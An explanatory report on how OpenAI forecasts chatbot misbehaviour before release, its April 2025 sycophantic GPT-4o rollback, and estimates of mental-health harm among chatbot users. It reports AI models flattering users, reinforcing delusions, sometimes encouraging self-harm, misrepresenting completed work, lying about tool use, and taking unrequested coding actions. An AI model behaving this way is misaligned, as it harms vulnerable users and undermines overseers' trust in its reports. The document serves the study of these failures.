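OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. They did not beat either the previous model's rates or the difficult prompts by more than chance could explain. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The new forecasts seemed to clearly beat the difficult prompts until the researchers corrected a mistake that had made those prompts look worse than they were. The advantage was then borderline, and the paper does not treat it as confirmation. The only forecasts available in time to inform the launch therefore had no proven advantage, although nine or 20 categories are too few to rule out a modest one.

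Even a perfect copy of the system would have to predict rates that change after release. The researchers found that the rate for a typical category often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions and other parts after release.

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its safety review before release, alongside red teaming and targeted tests. It calls the method a complementary signal, which fits these results. Testers still need difficult prompts to find rare and severe failures because, by the 3/n rule, a simulation of a million conversations that finds no failures cannot rule out one that occurs three times in a million.

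### What replayed conversations leave out

The simulation replaces one reply and then stops. If the new model is more flattering than the old one, a user might confide in it more, ask different questions and come back more often, but users wrote all the sampled messages to the old model. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve Williams and colleagues' forecasts. But their graders judged only the final reply, so they would have missed harm that builds up over several replies that each look acceptable. To continue the conversation, the researchers would also have to simulate the user's next message, and simulated patients have proved poor substitutes for real ones.

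The main study covered only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, API traffic, and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. People discussing something painful or embarrassing may be more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse to share their data. If so, the sample contains too few of the conversations that matter most for mental health, but outsiders can't check this.

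A rate per 100,000 replies also does not show who received the replies. Thirty-two replies that encourage dependence could go to 32 people, or to one person over many nights. The second case is probably more dangerous, though the rate is the same. Grading a reply does not show what happened afterwards either, such as whether the user laughed at it or stopped seeing friends because of it.

Programming tools need a different kind of simulation, because a model may read files, run commands and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in a single task. An unreleased model doing this on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. This second model could consult the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services.

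They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A language model acting as judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the tool simulation had none of these aids. But the judge and the tool simulation both ran on GPT-5.4, so they may share the same blind spots. Convincing simulations are also only a first step towards accurately forecasting how a model will behave with the public.

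Those forecasts would be useful because newer models have not improved in every respect. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though it rarely did so.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has the recent conversations that the method works best with. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations. Its creators collected them from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. The two OpenAI researchers had five of the company's newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates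 of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

The old conversations were still informative. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in half. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in tests using WildChat at about the rate seen in real use. Some forecasts were still far off. Sheahan and Carroll had to allow for errors of up to about 11 times too high or too low to cover 95% of the forecasts.

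The forecasts were worst for tasks in which a model uses tools or works through several steps. Six of the categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, are closely tied to such tasks, and their average error was about 37 times as large as that of the remaining categories. A few extreme errors can dominate an average, but the gap is still too large to ignore. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. All the real rates came from ChatGPT, so the errors could be even larger for a dedicated programming tool such as Codex.

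Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Without it, a grader may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a claim the model had already noted was false. Removing the reasoning raised the average error for the dishonesty categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Because WildChat is public, anyone can also use it to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been assessed with Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. This was surprising, since Petri uses invented scenarios about severe misconduct and WildChat consists largely of everyday requests. Both rankings may reflect how well a model behaves in general,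 in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and severe failures. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may have been "marking its own homework" when it judged OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Who can check the results

The same concern applies to the main study. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grading instructions, supplied the model that applied them and measured the outcome on conversations that outsiders cannot see. It also used the same graders for the forecasts and the rates in real conversations. If a grader misses about half of replies that encourage dependence in both, the forecast can look perfect even though both figures are half of what they should be. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but they can still be wrong. In the GPT-5.5 system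 card, for example, OpenAI traced a poor score on hate to requests for translations of hateful text, which its rules allow.

There are also good reasons to take the study seriously. The researchers registered their predictions and statistical tests in advance, and they published a result that went against their method. They also disclosed two mistakes that had made the method look better than it was, including a rate of 267.7 per 100,000 entered as 74. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left much of this out. Readers of the news could easily miss the unfavourable result. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the favourable comparison with difficult prompts, 92% against 54%, but not that the method failed to beat the previous model's rates.

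Li and colleagues provide a partial independent check. They examined an earlier version of OpenAI's method out of concern that the old model's replies, which remain in a replayed conversation, could influence the result. In their data, every model that judged the conversations rated those with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini. The difference remained even when they replaced up to nine of the last messages in each conversation. A replayed conversation therefore keeps traces of the original model.

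This matters most for comparisons between companies, such as a test of Claude on conversations that people had with ChatGPT. It should matter less when OpenAI replays GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models. Their study measured how test-like the conversations appeared, not how often models misbehaved, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's forecasts are accurate. Checking the forecasts would have required OpenAI's production traffic. Li and colleagues had only public conversations, which they consider unlikely to match any company's real traffic.

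Privacy is a good reason for companies not to publish users' real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies build or support newer public datasets, collected with users' consent, and check them against their own private records. Outsiders would then know better how far to trust a forecast from public data, though they would still depend on each company to do the check honestly.

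## How OpenAI approved and withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT

Even a company with good tests has to decide what to do when their results conflict. OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It released the update and began to withdraw it four days later.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements and a New York Times investigation. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the Times investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation contains much that OpenAI left out, but outsiders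 can't check most of the anonymous claims against documents.

### A reward for pleasing users

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

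An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest criticism of a business plan 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply gets 0.77 and the flattering one 0.54, so training favours honesty. With equal weights, the honest reply gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours flattery.

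Flattery overtakes honesty when the primary signal's weight falls below about 57%. If three separate changes each cut that weight by 15 percentage points from its original 90%, honesty would stay ahead after any one or two of them but fall behind after all three. Testing each change alone would therefore miss the problem. OpenAI did not give the real weights in its two statements.

Users can also rate a reply as soon as they have read it, before they have followed the advice or discovered that the business plan was bad. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

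The exact cause is less certain than the general mechanism. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's teams blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's longer statement gave only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time.

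### What each check found

Engineers made many versions of the update and chose one known internally as HH. The table compares OpenAI's account of the checks with the newspaper's.

| Check before release | OpenAI's account | New York Times report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good | The finalists had the highest scores for intelligence and safety |
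| A/B test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, according to one member |
| Sycophancy test | None in the release process | Work on one was under way |

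The accounts differ most on how clearly staff had identified the fault. OpenAI said that employees had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the tone team found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff raised the problem outside the formal test. The difference matters because managers have less reason to delay a launch over a vague feeling that something is wrong than over a specific fault.

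OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update, despite its good scores, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". No rule forced it to stop, since the evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Neither account gives the number of times similar misgivings had proved wrong before, which also affects how much weight the testers' concerns deserved.

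OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of its release process. Four months later, it measured sycophancy in a sample of replies from an A/B test of GPT-5. It could probably have graded the replies in the April trial the same way, instead of only counting how many people liked them.

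### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It later acknowledged that it should have announced the change proactively, and said it had expected the difference to be subtle. Altman did mention the update on X that Friday, saying it had improved intelligence and personality.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, according to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

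OpenAI monitored the update for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. According to Fortune, Altman wrote on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would "hopefully" reach paying users later that day.

OpenAI responded quickly, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a few days were enough for a very large number of people to encounter the fault.

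OpenAI may also have withdrawn HH quickly partly because the flattery was so obvious. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, whereas the people in the A/B test had liked HH. An average can look good even when a minority strongly dislikes a product, and public complaints make that minority visible. Subtler flattery might have drawn no jokes on social media while users kept rating it well.

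### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users that they were back on a more balanced version of GPT-4o. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so than the withdrawn update. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI did not want to return to an older version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

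In March, before HH, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". A few emails were not enough to tell how common the problem was, and the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

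The reward signal added in April can't explain why the March version was sycophantic. User ratings may have had some earlier influence, since OpenAI's first statement mentions them as a normal part of training. But research on open models suggests that ratings are only one cause of flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base models to released ones. Every base model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. Base models largely did not abandon a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did.

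*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces most of the increase in another set of open models to an early stage of that later training, when a model learns to imitate ideal replies. This stage generally added more sycophancy than any other on measures such as excessive validation. Neither study examined GPT-4o, but they make it plausible that the thumbs-up signal worsened an existing tendency, which would explain why removing the April update was not enough.

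### Return visits as a measure of success

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, many of its researchers judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The move was controversial, and some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

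OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure to the Times, saying that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return when ChatGPT is useful to them. Many users do return for that reason, but the measure doesn't distinguish them from users who return because the chatbot always agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues found that people are more willing to return to a flattering chatbot than to a critical one. A company that uses return visits to choose between versions therefore needs a separate measure of flattery, which OpenAI did not have when it chose HH.

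OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He reportedly wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

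In December, Altman declared a "code red" and ordered a further push to improve ChatGPT, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Turley was milder in public, saying that OpenAI wanted to "continue growing" and make ChatGPT feel "more intuitive and personal", according to Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025).

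OpenAI's target of 5% more daily users does not prove that the company weakened its safeguards, because faster answers or better search could attract those users. The December memo also postponed work on advertising, an obvious way for OpenAI to make money from its existing users.

Some of the pressure came from users. Those attached to GPT-4o found GPT-5 cold, and some begged Altman to keep the old model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users of the newer models can adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

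These concessions do not seem to have brought back the worst of GPT-4o's behaviour. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. Those records may provide more evidence about how growth affected the company's decisions.

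### Warnings in 2020 and a rushed test in 2024

OpenAI's staff had worried about emotional reliance long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI companions, used OpenAI's language model through its API. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said many users fell in love with their companions. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety or suicidal feelings.

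Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues considered Replika's use of the model too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users had been foreseen.

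Her statement is on the record, and other staff members' recollections support it, although all of them were looking back after the harm had become public. The episode also shows that OpenAI could act on a warning, at least when it concerned one customer. The company got another warning in 2024, when outside testers of a new voice mode began thanking the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The voice mode prompted the month-long study with MIT.

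In its May 2025 statement, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The company already knew about the danger of emotional reliance, though the growth may well have surprised it.

OpenAI had also faced complaints about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July of that year, The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed evaluations for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into one week. Three anonymous sources said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet the launch date, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

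The company disputed part of this account. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said it "didn't cut corners". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time for testing in future. A representative of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week had been enough but that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed before the model was ready and hired evaluators in several cities. The representative had also agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming.

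That fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, since it let the company keep the launch date without releasing a version that had produced alarming results. None of the sources claimed that the tests had missed a danger, and employees had expected the model to pass. The episode is evidence that a launch date could constrain testing, but it does not explain the failure a year later. Spending longer testing whether a model would help with biological weapons would not have revealed that a chatbot was too flattering.

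### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking launches over problems with personality or other behaviour, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and describe known limitations when announcing small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions before release, but only "in some cases", so outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept that promise.

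OpenAI published its first sycophancy results in August 2025, in the *GPT-5 System Card*. On a fixed set of realistic conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. In an early A/B test, sycophancy was less common in sampled replies from GPT-5 than in those from GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

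The A/B result is the more informative of the two because it comes from real use. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward signal. If the same kind of grader then judged the model, GPT-5 could score well partly by avoiding the forms of flattery that the grader recognised. A large reduction is also easier to achieve against a model as flattering as GPT-4o. For real use, the system card gives only the percentage reduction, so readers can't tell how many replies were still sycophantic.

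OpenAI was slower to test for emotional dependence and severe distress, and launched GPT-5 before it had finished tests for either. In October, it ran new tests on the 15 August version of its default model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 50.7% of that version's replies complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, and 27.3% complied with its policy on conversations showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. An update released on 3 October, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

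OpenAI deliberately built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older model's low scores do not mean that it usually failed such users, and the results exaggerate the improvement. But three months after promising to treat behaviour more seriously, the company released a major model without a finished test for two of the problems it had been discussing. It published the October results 24 days after the update.

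By 2026, OpenAI had added tests that use long simulated conversations, in which an AI plays a difficult user. These tests appear in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which compares several models. The table shows the share of each model's replies that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Subject of the conversations | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
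| Mental health | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on all three subjects. The figures come from later versions of the older models, so they may differ from what OpenAI saw before it launched GPT-5.5. But OpenAI knew when it released GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had done considerably worse than GPT-5.4 in the conversations about self-harm.

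That release was not necessarily a mistake. These conversations are deliberately difficult, the models ran without ChatGPT's other safeguards, and a deployment simulation predicted that replies breaking the mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. But OpenAI gives no pass mark for the results, so outsiders can't tell how low a score would block a launch. The system card also has no section on sycophancy, although its tests for emotional reliance and mental health cover some of the same behaviour.

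There is better evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to document smaller updates. It considered its release notes for the April 2025 update inadequate, but in August 2026 it published a safety report for a revision of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the new versions at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and included its first dedicated tests for teenage users.

Digital Trends reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. This supports OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new launch rules and how much from better training.

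### How far the case applies to other companies

OpenAI's mistake is unusually well documented because the company published an explanation and many employees spoke to reporters. A company that said less about a similar failure might look more careful than it was. One case can show how a flattering model gets past a company's checks, but not how often this happens at other companies.

Other companies faced some of the same pressures. Google declared its own "code red" after ChatGPT appeared (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in early 2023, and in long conversations the chatbot made threatening comments and told a Times columnist that it loved him. In February 2023, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended testing products on the public, saying, "You can't build the perfect product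 in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

But Anthropic, which faced the same competition, had an early sycophancy evaluation and so did not have the same gap in its tests. Its models could still be sycophantic, though. In the study by Jain and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models that became more sycophantic when given memory.

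## Estimates of mental health harm among chatbot users

Nobody could say how many ChatGPT users were in crisis until OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The company published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations and asked outside clinicians to review them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety team then analysed a sample of conversations that took place after GPT-5's release in August. The numbers of people in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure for that October.

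| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and mania is a state of extreme energy and elation. The top row may not include someone whose only symptom is a single delusion, because OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rows overlap, so their totals can't be added.

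OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error for these figures. It warned that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. For example, if 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users will flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimate will be 0.145%, when the true rate is 0.05%. OpenAI said it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, but did not say whether it had corrected the percentages for them. A detector also misses people who hide their distress or describe it in euphemisms.

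Multiplying the same percentages by the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 would be a mistake, because ChatGPT's users, models and safeguards have all changed. OpenAI expected its estimates to change as its methods and its users' behaviour did. The figures also don't describe the spring of 2025, when GPT-4o was at its most flattering, because the sample came later. They can't be turned into a yearly total either, because some people show signs in many weeks and others in only one.

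### Distress, poor replies and harm

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 counts ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. It doesn't measure how many replies fell short or how much harm ChatGPT caused. For example, a man who already plans to kill himself is in distress, but the chatbot has helped him if it gives a good reply and he calls a helpline. Poor replies don't always cause harm either, since a user might laugh off a reply that confirms her wild theory.

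OpenAI published how much poor replies had fallen, but not how common they were. It estimated that an October update had reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis and mania, 65% in those about suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Without the starting rates, a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also reported pass rates on tests, but the tests were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how common poor replies are in ordinary use. It is also uncertain what counts as a poor reply, because clinicians who judged replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

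In OpenAI's later study of replayed conversations, graders flagged about five of every 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia. That rate and the estimate that ten in 100,000 messages showed signs of psychosis or mania cover different models and months and use different definitions, so together they don't show that half of such messages got a bad answer.

To measure harm, researchers need to know what would have happened otherwise:

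harm caused = crises among users − crises the same people would have had without the chatbot

Nobody can observe how many chatbot users would show suicidal intent if they didn't use chatbots, so researchers have to estimate it from similar people who don't. OpenAI's figure suggests that 1,500 of every million users show suicidal intent in a given week. If 1,300 of a million similar non-users did too, chatbots might account for 200 cases, but if 1,700 did, chatbots might be preventing 200.

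The available rates of distress in the general population aren't suited to this calculation. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a US government study that found 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both numbers are far larger than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT users are unusually healthy, because the first covers depression over a whole year and the second a lasting tendency, while OpenAI counted what people typed in one week. A fair comparison would use the same symptoms, period, countries and age groups, and ask users and non-users the same questions.

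People in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) describes a study of Americans aged 18 to 24, about a third of whom had used a chatbot for help with their mental health. These users had more depression and anxiety than the others, as one would expect if depressed people look for help, whether or not the help works.

A company could avoid this problem with an A/B test that randomly gave some users a more cautious version of the model and compared how often each group later showed signs of crisis. Because both groups would use a chatbot, the test could not show how users would fare without one. Researchers would also need participants' consent to check hospital records, since the worst outcomes happen outside the conversation.

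### Cases found by journalists

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A later count by The Wall Street Journal, summarised by Digital Trends, linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting, though other companies' models were also involved in some cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, had documented almost 300 cases. The same person may be included in more than one of these counts.

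Reporters can learn things that logs don't contain, such as whether someone lost a job or went to hospital. But they hear only about people who come forward, or whose relatives or lawyers do, and they are unlikely to hear about a crisis that ended quietly. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide is also less likely to make the news. Dividing the number of reported cases by the number of users therefore doesn't give the rate of harm.

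The two figures are compatible because the newspaper counted 50 known crises that involved a chatbot, while OpenAI counted 560,000 users with possible symptoms from any cause. The number of people ChatGPT harmed could be much larger than 50 and much smaller than 560,000.

### Conversations donated by people who came to harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led group (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. The researchers found them through an online survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common delusions are among chatbot users.

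The team read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviours to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A Google model then labelled every message. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three researchers 77.9% of the time. Because suicide and violence are serious, two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for either. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages about suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of 133 about violence. Without that check, the count of messages about violence would have been 62% too high. This kind of error also makes OpenAI's percentages uncertain.

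Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they told users that their ideas had grand significance. Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

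When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases. In 9.9%, about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33% in one place and 17% in another.

Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They present this as a correlation. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express romantic interest.

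The researchers also classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. Their broad definition included summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. They had no logs from ordinary users for comparison, so the percentage can't show that these conversations were more sycophantic than most.

About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on similar material. The researchers built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. They had the newer models write the next reply and checked it for 16 of the behaviours Moore and colleagues defined. The newer models still showed behaviour typical of these spirals. But the histories contain the old chatbot's replies, which may influence the new model's, as in OpenAI's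 replayed conversations. No user read the new replies, so the test doesn't measure how much harm they do.

### A large sample of Claude conversations

Donated logs show in detail how a crisis unfolded, but estimating how often such exchanges occur requires a sample of all users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, analysed 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers studied what they call disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leaves people with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acting against their own values.

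To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". For conversations rated moderate or severe, the second model also looked for evidence that the user had been affected.

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | 95% confidence interval |
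|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | not stated in the text |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |
| Severe vulnerability | about 0.3% | not stated in the text |

"Potential" means that a chatbot said something that could mislead, such as confirming that the government was plotting against the user, whether or not the user believed it. Signs that a user believed it included confronting supposed conspirators, ending a relationship or telling the chatbot "you've opened my eyes". Most users who showed these signs still held the belief when the conversation ended. Users who acted against their own values had often sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then regretted it.

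These percentages are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's figures, which are shares of users. The percentages also cover much more than mental illness. A fabricated fact can count as severe distortion, and someone can count as severely vulnerable after a bereavement or the loss of a home.

The narrow confidence intervals account for sampling error, but not for mistakes by the model that rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that counts "severe" as a match when the human chose "moderate". When fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe, a few such errors could change the result a lot. The researchers don't regard their rates as precise. They think the figures for actual effects are probably too low, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never come back to tell it.

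The rates also depend on what people use a chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of Claude's use. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could have a much higher overall rate even if its replies were no worse.

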